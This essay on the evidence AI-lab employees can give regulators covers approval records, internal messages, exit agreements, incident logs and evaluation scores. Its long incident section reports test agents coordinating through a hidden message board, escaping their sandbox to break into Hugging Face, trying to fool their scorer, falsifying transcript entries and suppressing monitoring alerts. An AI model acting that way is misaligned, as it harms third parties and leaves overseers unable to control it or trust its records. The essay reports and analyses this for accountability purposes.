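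The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the newspaper he had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the board found out about the tests through reports of Bing acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

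At that point the allegation looked weak. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called it Kokotajlo's only specific complaint, and noted that it rested on what "some employees believed" and that Microsoft denied it. Microsoft then reversed its denial. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan later wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the reversal came after the whistleblower's report and press scrutiny, and that the test had used GPT-4 before the safety board approved it.

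Public evidence of the test already existed, but it wasn't enough to identify the model. Fortune (2023) had found a complaint about the chatbot from a user in India, posted on a support forum in November 2022. Microsoft had told Semafor in February 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Even if that statement was accurate about 2020, it didn't show which model Microsoft was testing two years later.

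A regulator with the power to compel disclosure could have settled the matter with Microsoft's log of which model answered Indian users on which dates and the safety board's list of reviews. It wouldn't have had to choose between Kokotajlo's word and Shaw's. Kokotajlo didn't need to have these records, because his account gave the product, the country, the year and the name of the board, which was enough for a regulator to request them. The regulator could also have asked each company for its own copy of the board's records, which would have made a missing approval easier to confirm.

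### What messages and emails add

Approval records show what a committee decided. To prove that someone misrepresented the decision, a regulator also needs evidence of what that person knew when they spoke.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the same joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. The board's minutes could show that Altman's statement was wrong, but not that he knew it was, because he might have misread a summary or relied on a colleague. To show that he knew, an investigator would look for an email or message that gave him the correct number before he spoke to the directors.

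SB 53 has a good-faith exception for false public statements, so a regulator also needs evidence of what the company knew when it made them. A test result can prove that an announcement was untrue, but good faith is much harder to claim if a message shows that its author had received that result the day before.

The allegation about the three enhancements is also far easier to investigate than Toner's more general one. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions", which is too general for an official to look up. The allegation about the enhancements includes a number, a committee and a season, so an official can look for a particular set of minutes.

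Staff warnings can be as informative as executives' replies. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the account of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner wrote a memo arguing that the company did too little to protect its model weights and technical secrets from spies, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says that he received an official warning for sharing it, and that when OpenAI later fired him, someone told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again. The main official reason for the firing was a leak of information. Mowshowitz cautioned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side.

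The date of such a memo may matter more to a regulator than its arguments. If an employee sent it before the incident, the company can't claim that nobody had raised the risk. The engineer may have unintentionally created similar evidence by asking a manager in writing about the missing safeguards. That message would show that the manager knew of the problem from that day, and the company should have it on its own servers.

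Messages can also show pressure to release a model, though it is easy to read too much into them. The Sun Journal carried a report that OpenAI sent invitations to a launch party for GPT-4o in 2024 before safety testing had begun. That suggests the company expected to release the model whatever the tests found. But it also had a fallback plan, and its staff prepared a risk scorecard for the Safety Advisory Group. The invitations support a claim that the schedule was rushed, but they don't prove that the company skipped a required step.

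### How messages mislead

Lawsuits have made many of OpenAI's internal communications public, and some of them are easy to misread without the rest of the thread. GeekWire published part of a 2017 exchange about whether Microsoft should supply OpenAI with computing power. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, told Satya Nadella, the chief executive, that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter". Zander also wrote that publicity from Altman and Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, would help build momentum for Microsoft's cloud business. Someone who read only one of these statements would misjudge Zander's view. Even a reader of both can't judge how strong his objection was, because the public version omits the figures.

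A shorter message is weaker evidence when read alone. Fortune (2026) reported that a text reading "Sam this is very bad" became a meme during the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. On its own, the line doesn't identify what was bad. An employee's screenshot of a damning sentence has the same problem, so the regulator will want all the text before and after it.

Jokes in chat are especially easy to misread. "Ship it and pray" might be a confession, a complaint, or something the team writes before every release. An investigator can search for earlier uses of the phrase and check whether the sender also raised a concern that day, such as by objecting in a meeting or filing a ticket. A regulator that quotes a running joke in a lawsuit will look foolish and may damage the rest of its case.

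Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof that its content is true. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported sworn testimony in the Musk case from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman once told her, incorrectly, that the company's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Murati is a direct witness to what Altman told her, but not necessarily to what the lawyers had decided, so an investigator would ask the lawyers about that.

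If an engineer writes in a chat that "the committee never signed off", the state may be unable to use the message in court to prove that the committee didn't sign off. California makes an exception for statements by people authorised to speak for a company, but a junior employee may not qualify. The state could still use the message to show that the managers who read it had notice of a problem. These rules don't stop an official from demanding the committee's minutes.

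The trial also shows the limits of testimony without the underlying records. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was asked to assume the facts, so his testimony doesn't help establish them. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so a regulator investigating whether OpenAI skipped a safety review would still need the review records.

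People who assemble internal evidence often include original messages so that readers can see the wording for themselves. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman in 2023. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirmed that it contained screenshots, so the directors could read some of the original words. A regulator with subpoena power, which the directors lacked, can ask for the whole conversation.

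### Legal advice

Some of the most revealing messages are to or from the company's lawyers. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. The privilege belongs to the company, so an employee can't waive it by forwarding an email. The privilege covers the communication but not the underlying facts, so a regulator can still demand a test score even if someone sent it to a lawyer.

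A regulator that reads privileged material can damage its own case. In *Rico v. Mitsubishi Motors Corp.* (2007), the plaintiffs' lawyer obtained notes of a private strategy meeting between Mitsubishi's lawyers and expert witnesses. He studied the notes and used them to question those experts. The California Supreme Court upheld an order disqualifying the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts from the case. It held that a lawyer who receives obviously privileged material should read only enough to recognise that it is privileged, and then notify the other side.

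If state lawyers read a memo from the company's general counsel in an employee's folder, the company could challenge them in court. Even if the lawyers win, they may lose months while the court works out who read what. An employee can avoid this by leaving out the memo's contents. It is usually safe to state that a legal memo exists, when it was sent and who received it. The regulator can then ask the company to justify withholding it, or have lawyers from outside the investigation review it.

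Privilege may also affect employees who first report a problem inside the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that OpenAI's whistleblower channels run through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* criticised OpenAI's policy for giving no assurance that the company won't use privilege to shield its internal investigations. If OpenAI did so, a regulator might never see what the company concluded about an employee's complaint. The employee could still report the original facts to the Attorney General.

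In a case like the one Murati described, a company that defends a release by arguing that its lawyers approved it generally can't use legal privilege to withhold their advice.

### Meta's chatbot rules

Sometimes a record's value as evidence lies mostly in its exact wording. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide what behaviour was acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them.

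Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. If a source had only described Meta's rules as too lax about children, the company would probably have replied with a general assurance that it takes child safety seriously. The exact wording was much harder to explain away, and the list of approvers made it difficult to blame one careless author.

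The document had limits as evidence. According to the document itself, the standards did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers. An investigator would also need chat records to determine how often a chatbot had actually spoken to a child in this way.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the day after the report. He asked Meta for every draft and version of the standards, a list of the products they covered, and the identities of the people responsible for them. He needed only the document's title to write that request. It is much less certain that he would have made it if the report had given only the title and a paraphrase, because he was responding to a public scandal that the quotation had caused. An official with a legal duty to enforce a rule shouldn't need a scandal to act, but a busy one may also respond faster to a quoted sentence than to a paraphrase.

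### When the document is the violation

The rules at Meta were evidence about how its chatbots might behave, but a confidentiality agreement can itself break the law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, prohibits impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to it, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to. In 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over the wording of a confidentiality form, although it knew of no case in which the form had stopped an employee from reporting.

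OpenAI's agreements with employees became an issue in 2024. According to AIWI, the company had pressed departing employees to sign exit agreements that permanently barred them from criticising it or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said the equity he risked was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements illegally prevented employees from warning regulators.

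According to Transformer, insiders believed that the agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such disclosures. An official can resolve much of that disagreement by reading the clause to see whether it exempts reports to the government, and whether the employee must first notify the company or get its consent. The official can't determine either from a complaint that the agreement is "extremely restrictive". A mild-looking duty to notify the company might restrict reports to the SEC, even though a sweeping ban on public criticism might not.

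OpenAI's attempts to undo the agreements show that exact wording can matter. Mowshowitz collected the emails it sent to former employees. In some, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, received an email "releasing" him from the ban on criticism. Recipients of either email could truthfully report that OpenAI was no longer holding them to that ban, but a company can change its intentions more easily than it can take back a release. Schlatter also noticed that his email didn't lift the ban on acknowledging the agreement, so he asked for permission before he mentioned it. Beth Barnes, another former employee, found the status of her email unclear because her agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides.

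An employee usually doesn't have to take anything to supply this kind of evidence, because they are a party to the contract and may already hold a copy lawfully. The SEC's rule also prevents the company from using a secrecy clause to stop them from showing it to the SEC. The text could also matter to California officials because, as Bullock and Arnold note, the state's general whistleblower law forbids employers to adopt policies that prevent employees from reporting violations to the government.

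One person's copy of an agreement doesn't show how many others signed one or whether their terms differed. Schlatter had no equity, so his agreement contained no threat to it, but later employees did face that threat. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. A regulator that wanted the actual number, or all the versions, would have to get them from OpenAI.

An employee's copy also doesn't show who at the company knew about its terms. Altman said he had not known that the agreements let OpenAI take back equity. AIWI points to Vox reporting that senior leaders, including Altman, knew about the provisions and signed off on them. A signature is strong evidence that someone approved a document, but executives sign long documents they haven't read. Emails discussing the clause would be better proof of knowledge, but a departing employee is unlikely to have them.

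OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and released most former employees from them. It is not publicly known whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

### What the employee can describe

| Record | What a description can supply | What a paraphrase loses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, sign-off or exception | The model, the committee, the date and who keeps the file | Little, apart from detailed conditions |
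| Missing approval | The usual process, and earlier releases that followed it | Nothing, because there is no document to copy |
| Meeting notes | The date, who attended and what they decided | How firmly people objected, and on what grounds |
| Messages and emails | The sender, recipients, date, channel and subject | Exact words, tone and the rest of the thread |
| Internal rules | The title, version and owner | The line between what the rules allow and forbid |
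| Legal advice | Its existence, date, sender and recipients | The contents, which the employee should leave out |
| The employee's own agreement | Who signed it, and when | Most of its value, so the employee should send their copy |

Messages and internal rules are difficult to report because they are less convincing when paraphrased and usually belong to the company. An employee can often solve this by quoting one important sentence and identifying its source. That sentence gives the regulator a reason to act, and the regulator can get the rest from the company. The employee should say whether the quotation comes from notes or memory, because the company can easily use a misquotation to attack the whole report.

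This approach also narrows a disagreement among AI researchers about how much employees should disclose. In 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn about risks from AI. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that disclosing a laboratory's confidential information "can be outright dangerous" and would destroy the trust that gets safety staff invited to sensitive meetings. The signatories accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily. A letter to a regulator that identifies a committee's minutes and quotes one line from them reveals very little compared with publishing the minutes, though colleagues may still resent it.

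## Incident records and logs

When an AI system does something that nobody decided on, such as breaking out of a test or attacking another company, the evidence is mostly in automatic computer logs and the notes of the engineers who respond, rather than in the minutes and emails that record people's decisions. A regulator enforcing SB 53's incident-reporting duty needs both the logs and the notes to establish what happened and when the company discovered it.

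| Record | What it holds | What it can establish | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident tickets and timelines | Alerts, responders' findings and decisions, with times | When staff learned of a problem, whom they told and what they did | Often years, but staff can edit a timeline or write it weeks later |
| Transcripts of AI agents | The instructions, reasoning, commands and results from one run | What the model did, and the reasons it wrote down | A restart can erase recent activity while the run is still going |
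| Network and access logs | Which machine or account connected to what, and when | That an intrusion happened, and what it reached | Often weeks or months; wiping a machine destroys logs kept only there |
| Training logs | Settings, data, attempts at tasks, the score for each attempt, saved versions of the model | What the training rewarded, and whether similar behaviour had happened before | Settings and scores may last for years; full transcripts are bulky, so a company may delete them sooner |

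The lifespans are rough, because each company chooses its own settings.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI had given these agents ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment without direct internet access, but all could download software from an internal store that ran on Artifactory.

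Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from that group. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages in the software store and reach the internet through it.

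On 10 July, an agent found valid Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. By 13 July, when Hugging Face locked them out, the agents had run code on 41 of the production units that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and had come across the name of OpenAI's software server in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on 21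 July.

OpenAI confirmed the connection by comparing its records with the victim's. A regulator can do the same by demanding logs from both companies. Losey's *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* lists commands, messages, credentials, access records, alerts, code and "a trail of human decisions" as evidence.

### When OpenAI's staff noticed

The human decisions are mostly in alerts and tickets. OpenAI's report describes several occasions before the attack when staff saw part of the problem:

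- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and instances of internet access that OpenAI did not allow.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
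- On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the store, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, saved its storage and built a replacement.

Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents had started a new message board by the next day.

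Responders identified the message board on 27 June, eight days before the store's failure led to a full investigation, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or of how significant the agents' communication was. If the responders opened a ticket on 27 June, it should show who knew, whom they told and why they let the run continue. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company "ignored or missed" earlier signs, and tickets are the best evidence of which it did.

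The dates also affect the reporting deadline, because SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. For an attack that happened in July, that period can't begin with a June ticket, but the ticket could start it for what the agents had already done by June, if that conduct met the law's definition of a critical safety incident. It is far from certain that it did.

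A timeline written afterwards is much easier to use than a pile of tickets, but its author chooses what to include. The table of key technical events at the end of OpenAI's report lists what agents did on 26 and 29 June but omits the alert of 27 June and what the internal team saw in May. OpenAI disclosed both in the body of the report, but a regulator that received only the table would conclude that staff first noticed a problem in July. Details can also change when other people retell the events. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does.

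### What the victim's logs showed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the attacker's log contained more than 17,000 events. The company used AI to read them, which took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial AI services blocked its requests because their safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face instead ran a freely available model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

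A fuller account followed in late July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face could reconstruct so much partly because, while fighting off the intrusion, it retrieved some of the attacker's logs from an outside machine that the agents had hijacked. It then matched them with the logs from its own servers.

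These records were strong evidence of what the attack had reached. Hugging Face could state, for example, that the only customer content involved was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with hacking tests. The logs were weaker evidence of who was responsible and why. Hugging Face's summary described a single agent trying to steal the solutions to its test.

Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), later read the agents' transcripts and reached a different view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They didn't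 submit their flags because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating.

This difference could matter in law. One of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident involves a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, and a plan to fool a scorer comes closer to that than stealing answers does. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as the investigators' report, still described the agents as trying to find or steal solutions on Hugging Face, although it also covered their attempts to deceive the scorer.

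### The METR and Redwood investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another independent research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. None covered whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators could not run the internal model that led the attack or search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for each set of data.

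The investigators worked from two main sources. The first was a copy of the message board, with 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had split up to post, and the investigators pieced the entries together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The second source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, which included each model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Most were extremely long, and many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words).

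About 1,200 agents had used the board. Roughly 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had never intended to release. About 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

The transcripts recorded the agents' reasoning, which no server log could provide. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and wrote down why they were joining in anyway. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators also searched for agents that had considered warning a human. They found between three and six, none of which gave a warning.

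No team could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, and then checked selected passages themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that took time to catch. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, when an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it was misleading them.

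### How the findings changed with more data

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. The investigators wrote a draft but said they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data was.

On their second visit, the investigators tested how complete their transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then ran a larger check, which suggested that the transcripts covered about 30 percent of the relevant activity. At this stage the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation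 had been.

The investigators had already proposed a wider search for records. OpenAI at first chose to continue with the smaller set, saying the rest would take much longer to assemble. On the third visit, it delivered about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time, they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted them and found the probable author of six more.

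The investigators could only then describe how the agents had worked together. Hundreds of agents had divided up research projects, and one coordinator had sent hundreds of assignments to others. The investigators also found that some transcripts contained false entries, and they corrected their own basic misreading of "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages. They had taken it to be a stage in a project, but it was part of an agent's name.

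Much of the difference came from how OpenAI selected the transcripts. It had compiled the earlier set by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. For the third visit, it searched ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July for the name of the message board's folder and the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. A regulator that asks for "transcripts related to the attack" lets the company decide which ones to provide. If the regulator specifies the test, the dates and the folder name, the company has much less choice, and an employee could supply all three details in one sentence.

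### What each report left out

| Subject | OpenAI's technical report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Events before July | Message boards and internet access from May, and the alert of 27 June | Almost nothing, because nearly all the data began on 7 July |
| The agents' reasoning and messages | Summarised, with few direct quotations | Quoted and analysed at length |
| Scale of the cooperation | Described in general terms | Counts of agents and messages, with an account of the main projects |
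| How far the attack reached | Systems, credentials and data, with times | Out of scope |
| OpenAI's detection and response | Described in detail | Out of scope |
| Role of training | Examples and trends | Out of scope |
| Tampering with transcripts | Acknowledged | Counted, with its history |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report contained neither code nor the agents' instructions. The investigators did describe the instructions, which told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Their description is important evidence because it rules out the explanation that OpenAI forgot to forbid cheating.

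The two reports seem to conflict on tampering. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers or monitors ultimately see. The investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI did not observe the attempts the investigators found. A regulator could check by demanding every log of the same run and comparing them.

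Neither report is fully independent of OpenAI, which wrote one and supplied all the transcripts for the other. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

### What the training rewarded

Only OpenAI's report covers the training logs. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, software scores each attempt, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. If cheating earns a high score, the model learns to cheat. A training log can show which attempts scored well and how often a behaviour appeared as training went on.

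After the attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of recorded attempts from past training and testing and found several that resembled what had happened in July. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the interface didn't allow. It took full control of its machine to change the time, and OpenAI says the model received a reward in cases like this too.

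OpenAI also looked for trends in training runs that had contributed to the internal model. In one run, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training continued. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

This is good evidence that the attack had precursors and that training had encouraged them. It doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew at the time, because OpenAI describes finding these patterns in reviews after the incident. To prove knowledge, a regulator would need a dated record of someone looking at the patterns, such as a message about a faulty scorer or a ticket reporting that agents were cheating. The logs alone would support the weaker claim that OpenAI could have found the problem earlier.

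The published trends are also hard to check. OpenAI's chart of the probing covers only part of one training run, and AI systems probably classified most of the behaviour, since no one could read millions of attempts. A regulator would want the underlying attempts and scores, and the same analysis for other runs. An employee who worked on the training could tell the regulator which runs to ask about and which tasks had faulty scoring.

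Training logs can also help a regulator check whether a company has dealt with a dangerous model. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the internal model's family had been shut down. Six days later, OpenAI found another saved version and shut it down too. A complete list of saved versions would have let an outsider check the first report.

### Missing and false entries

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained output that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found involved small, obvious tests. They think the true share is somewhat higher, because their search missed some cases they already knew about. They also looked for more ambitious falsification and found none, but couldn't rule it out, since a successful attempt might leave no trace in the transcript. The agents' written reasoning suggested that the falsification was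 meant mainly to fool the scorer, not people, but someone who relied on one of these transcripts could still be misled.

Accidental gaps were more common. Most of the transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because an agent's working environment sometimes reset to an earlier state and erased the latest part of the record. The investigators estimated that resets had erased the record of 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after discovering the message board. Other transcripts ended before the agent stopped working.

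The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours out. That is accurate enough for a history of the attack, but could be a problem in a dispute over a 24-hour deadline. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions as a check, so it must have had another record of them, which a regulator should also ask for.

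Repairs can destroy evidence too. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's switch to a new software store on 6 July erased the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI says it had saved the old store's storage the day before, so copies may survive in that backup. When OpenAI discovered the wider intrusion later in July, it wiped and reinstalled the machines that it knew agents had compromised. This was a sensible way to remove an intruder, but it would also have destroyed any logs that existed only on those machines. A preservation demand has to allow for emergency repairs, perhaps by requiring the company to copy a machine's storage before wiping it.

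Even the lack of an alert may prove little. It is much weaker evidence than a missing approval form, because the system being monitored could have suppressed the alert. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

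### What an employee could have reported

If someone at OpenAI had written to the Attorney General on 28 June, they could have accurately reported that a monitoring tool had flagged an ExploitGym run the day before, that agents in the run were leaving each other messages in the software store, and that on-call staff had decided not to stop the run. Those details would have been precise enough for an official to request the alert, any ticket and the contents of the store.

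The letter wouldn't have sounded very alarming, and an official might reasonably have put it aside as a technical curiosity. The agents had gained administrator control of the store on 26 June, but OpenAI's responders did not find the evidence until 5 July.

A letter written a month later could have been just as honest and still missed the scale of the attack. The first 80 transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators would have supported a description of dozens of agents trying to cheat on a test, but they did not show that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Even an employee who knew the total might have written only that agents "exceeded the limits of the test", which is true but omits that many of them recognised this and continued.

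Copying the logs would not have solved the problem. An employee would have had trouble choosing the right transcripts, since OpenAI's own first selections covered less than a third of the activity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used AI to examine more than 7 billion logs, and that outside experts estimated the computing cost at $4 million to $15 million. A state office that received a few hundred transcripts from an employee would have needed specialists and a lot of computing to interpret them. Some AI services might have refused to read them, as happened to Hugging Face.

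The files were also dangerous because the agents had posted working credentials, attack tools, and private data from Hugging Face on the message board. An employee who took a copy home would have had another company's stolen secrets on a personal laptop. The copy could also have contained falsified entries, and the employee would have had no second log to check it against.

The large logs therefore had to come from OpenAI, but the request for them could have been short. The most useful facts were the name of the test, the dates of the runs, the message board's location and the time of the 27 June alert. People who worked on the response could have known these without copying any logs. Officials would still have needed outside experts to interpret the material, as OpenAI did.

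Time was the harder problem, because OpenAI replaced the software store eight days after the imaginary letter of 28 June, and few regulators could understand a letter and send a preservation demand that quickly. An employee who had noted the wording of two or three messages, with the date and the folder's name, would at least have given officials something to compare with whatever OpenAI later produced.

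## Evaluation results

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, and investigators reconstructed the attack from the test's transcripts. Companies run such tests, called evaluations, mainly to score what a model can do or how it behaves. A safety framework can then make the company's promises depend on that score.

Suppose the hacking test at the engineer's company has 50 tasks, and the framework sets the limit at 20 percent. The new model solved 12, so the results page shows 24 percent. The engineer can put that number in a letter without copying anything, but the Attorney General also needs to know how the company produced it.

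### What an evaluation leaves behind

| Part of the record | What it holds | In the engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The problems, and the rule for marking each one | 50 hacking problems; the model solves one by retrieving a hidden file |
| Settings | The model version, tools, time limit, number of attempts and safeguards | The version saved on 1 March; a command line; one two-hour attempt per task; safeguards off |
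| Raw outputs | The transcript of each attempt | 50 transcripts |
| Scores | The mark for each task, and the total | 12 solved and 38 failed, or 24 percent |
| Written judgement | The company's conclusion about the risk, with reasons | A two-page memo to the committee |

The results page may show only the total. The settings may be in a separate file, the transcripts in bulk storage and the memo among the committee's papers. An employee who can tell the regulator where to find each one saves several rounds of questions.

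The written judgement matters most when the company's threshold isn't a number. In OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level for hacking by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal". Nobody can compare 24 percent directly with that description. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level because early results were so strong. To check a decision like that, a regulator would need the memo in which staff compared the results with the wording of the threshold.

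### What has to come with the score

A model's name may not identify which version was tested, because a developer can keep training a model and save newer versions under the same name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. The earlier version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If a company released the newer version but published the earlier score, it would be reporting an accurate result for a different version.

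The name of a test can also be ambiguous. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 100 percent on a hacking test called ExploitBench and 39 percent on a version rebuilt with recently discovered software flaws. A letter that gives only "the ExploitBench score" could refer to either result.

The total also depends on how the tester counts repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each task on any one attempt. If the tester averages all the attempts, the score will be about 20 percent. If the tester allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved when any succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Both methods are valid, but a framework's limit is of little use unless the company uses the same method every time.

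A model may score low only because the company gave it too little time or poor tools. An employee who knows that the company cut the time limit from eight hours to thirty minutes before the final run should include that in the report, because the regulator can't tell from the score.

A model whose safeguards make it refuse every attack will fail every task in a hacking test, however skilled it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes testing without the usual safeguards as standard for hacking evaluations. A score with the safeguards off measures what the model can do, while a score with them on is closer to what an ordinary customer could get from it. The employee should state whether the safeguards were on, because the framework's wording determines which kind of score counts.

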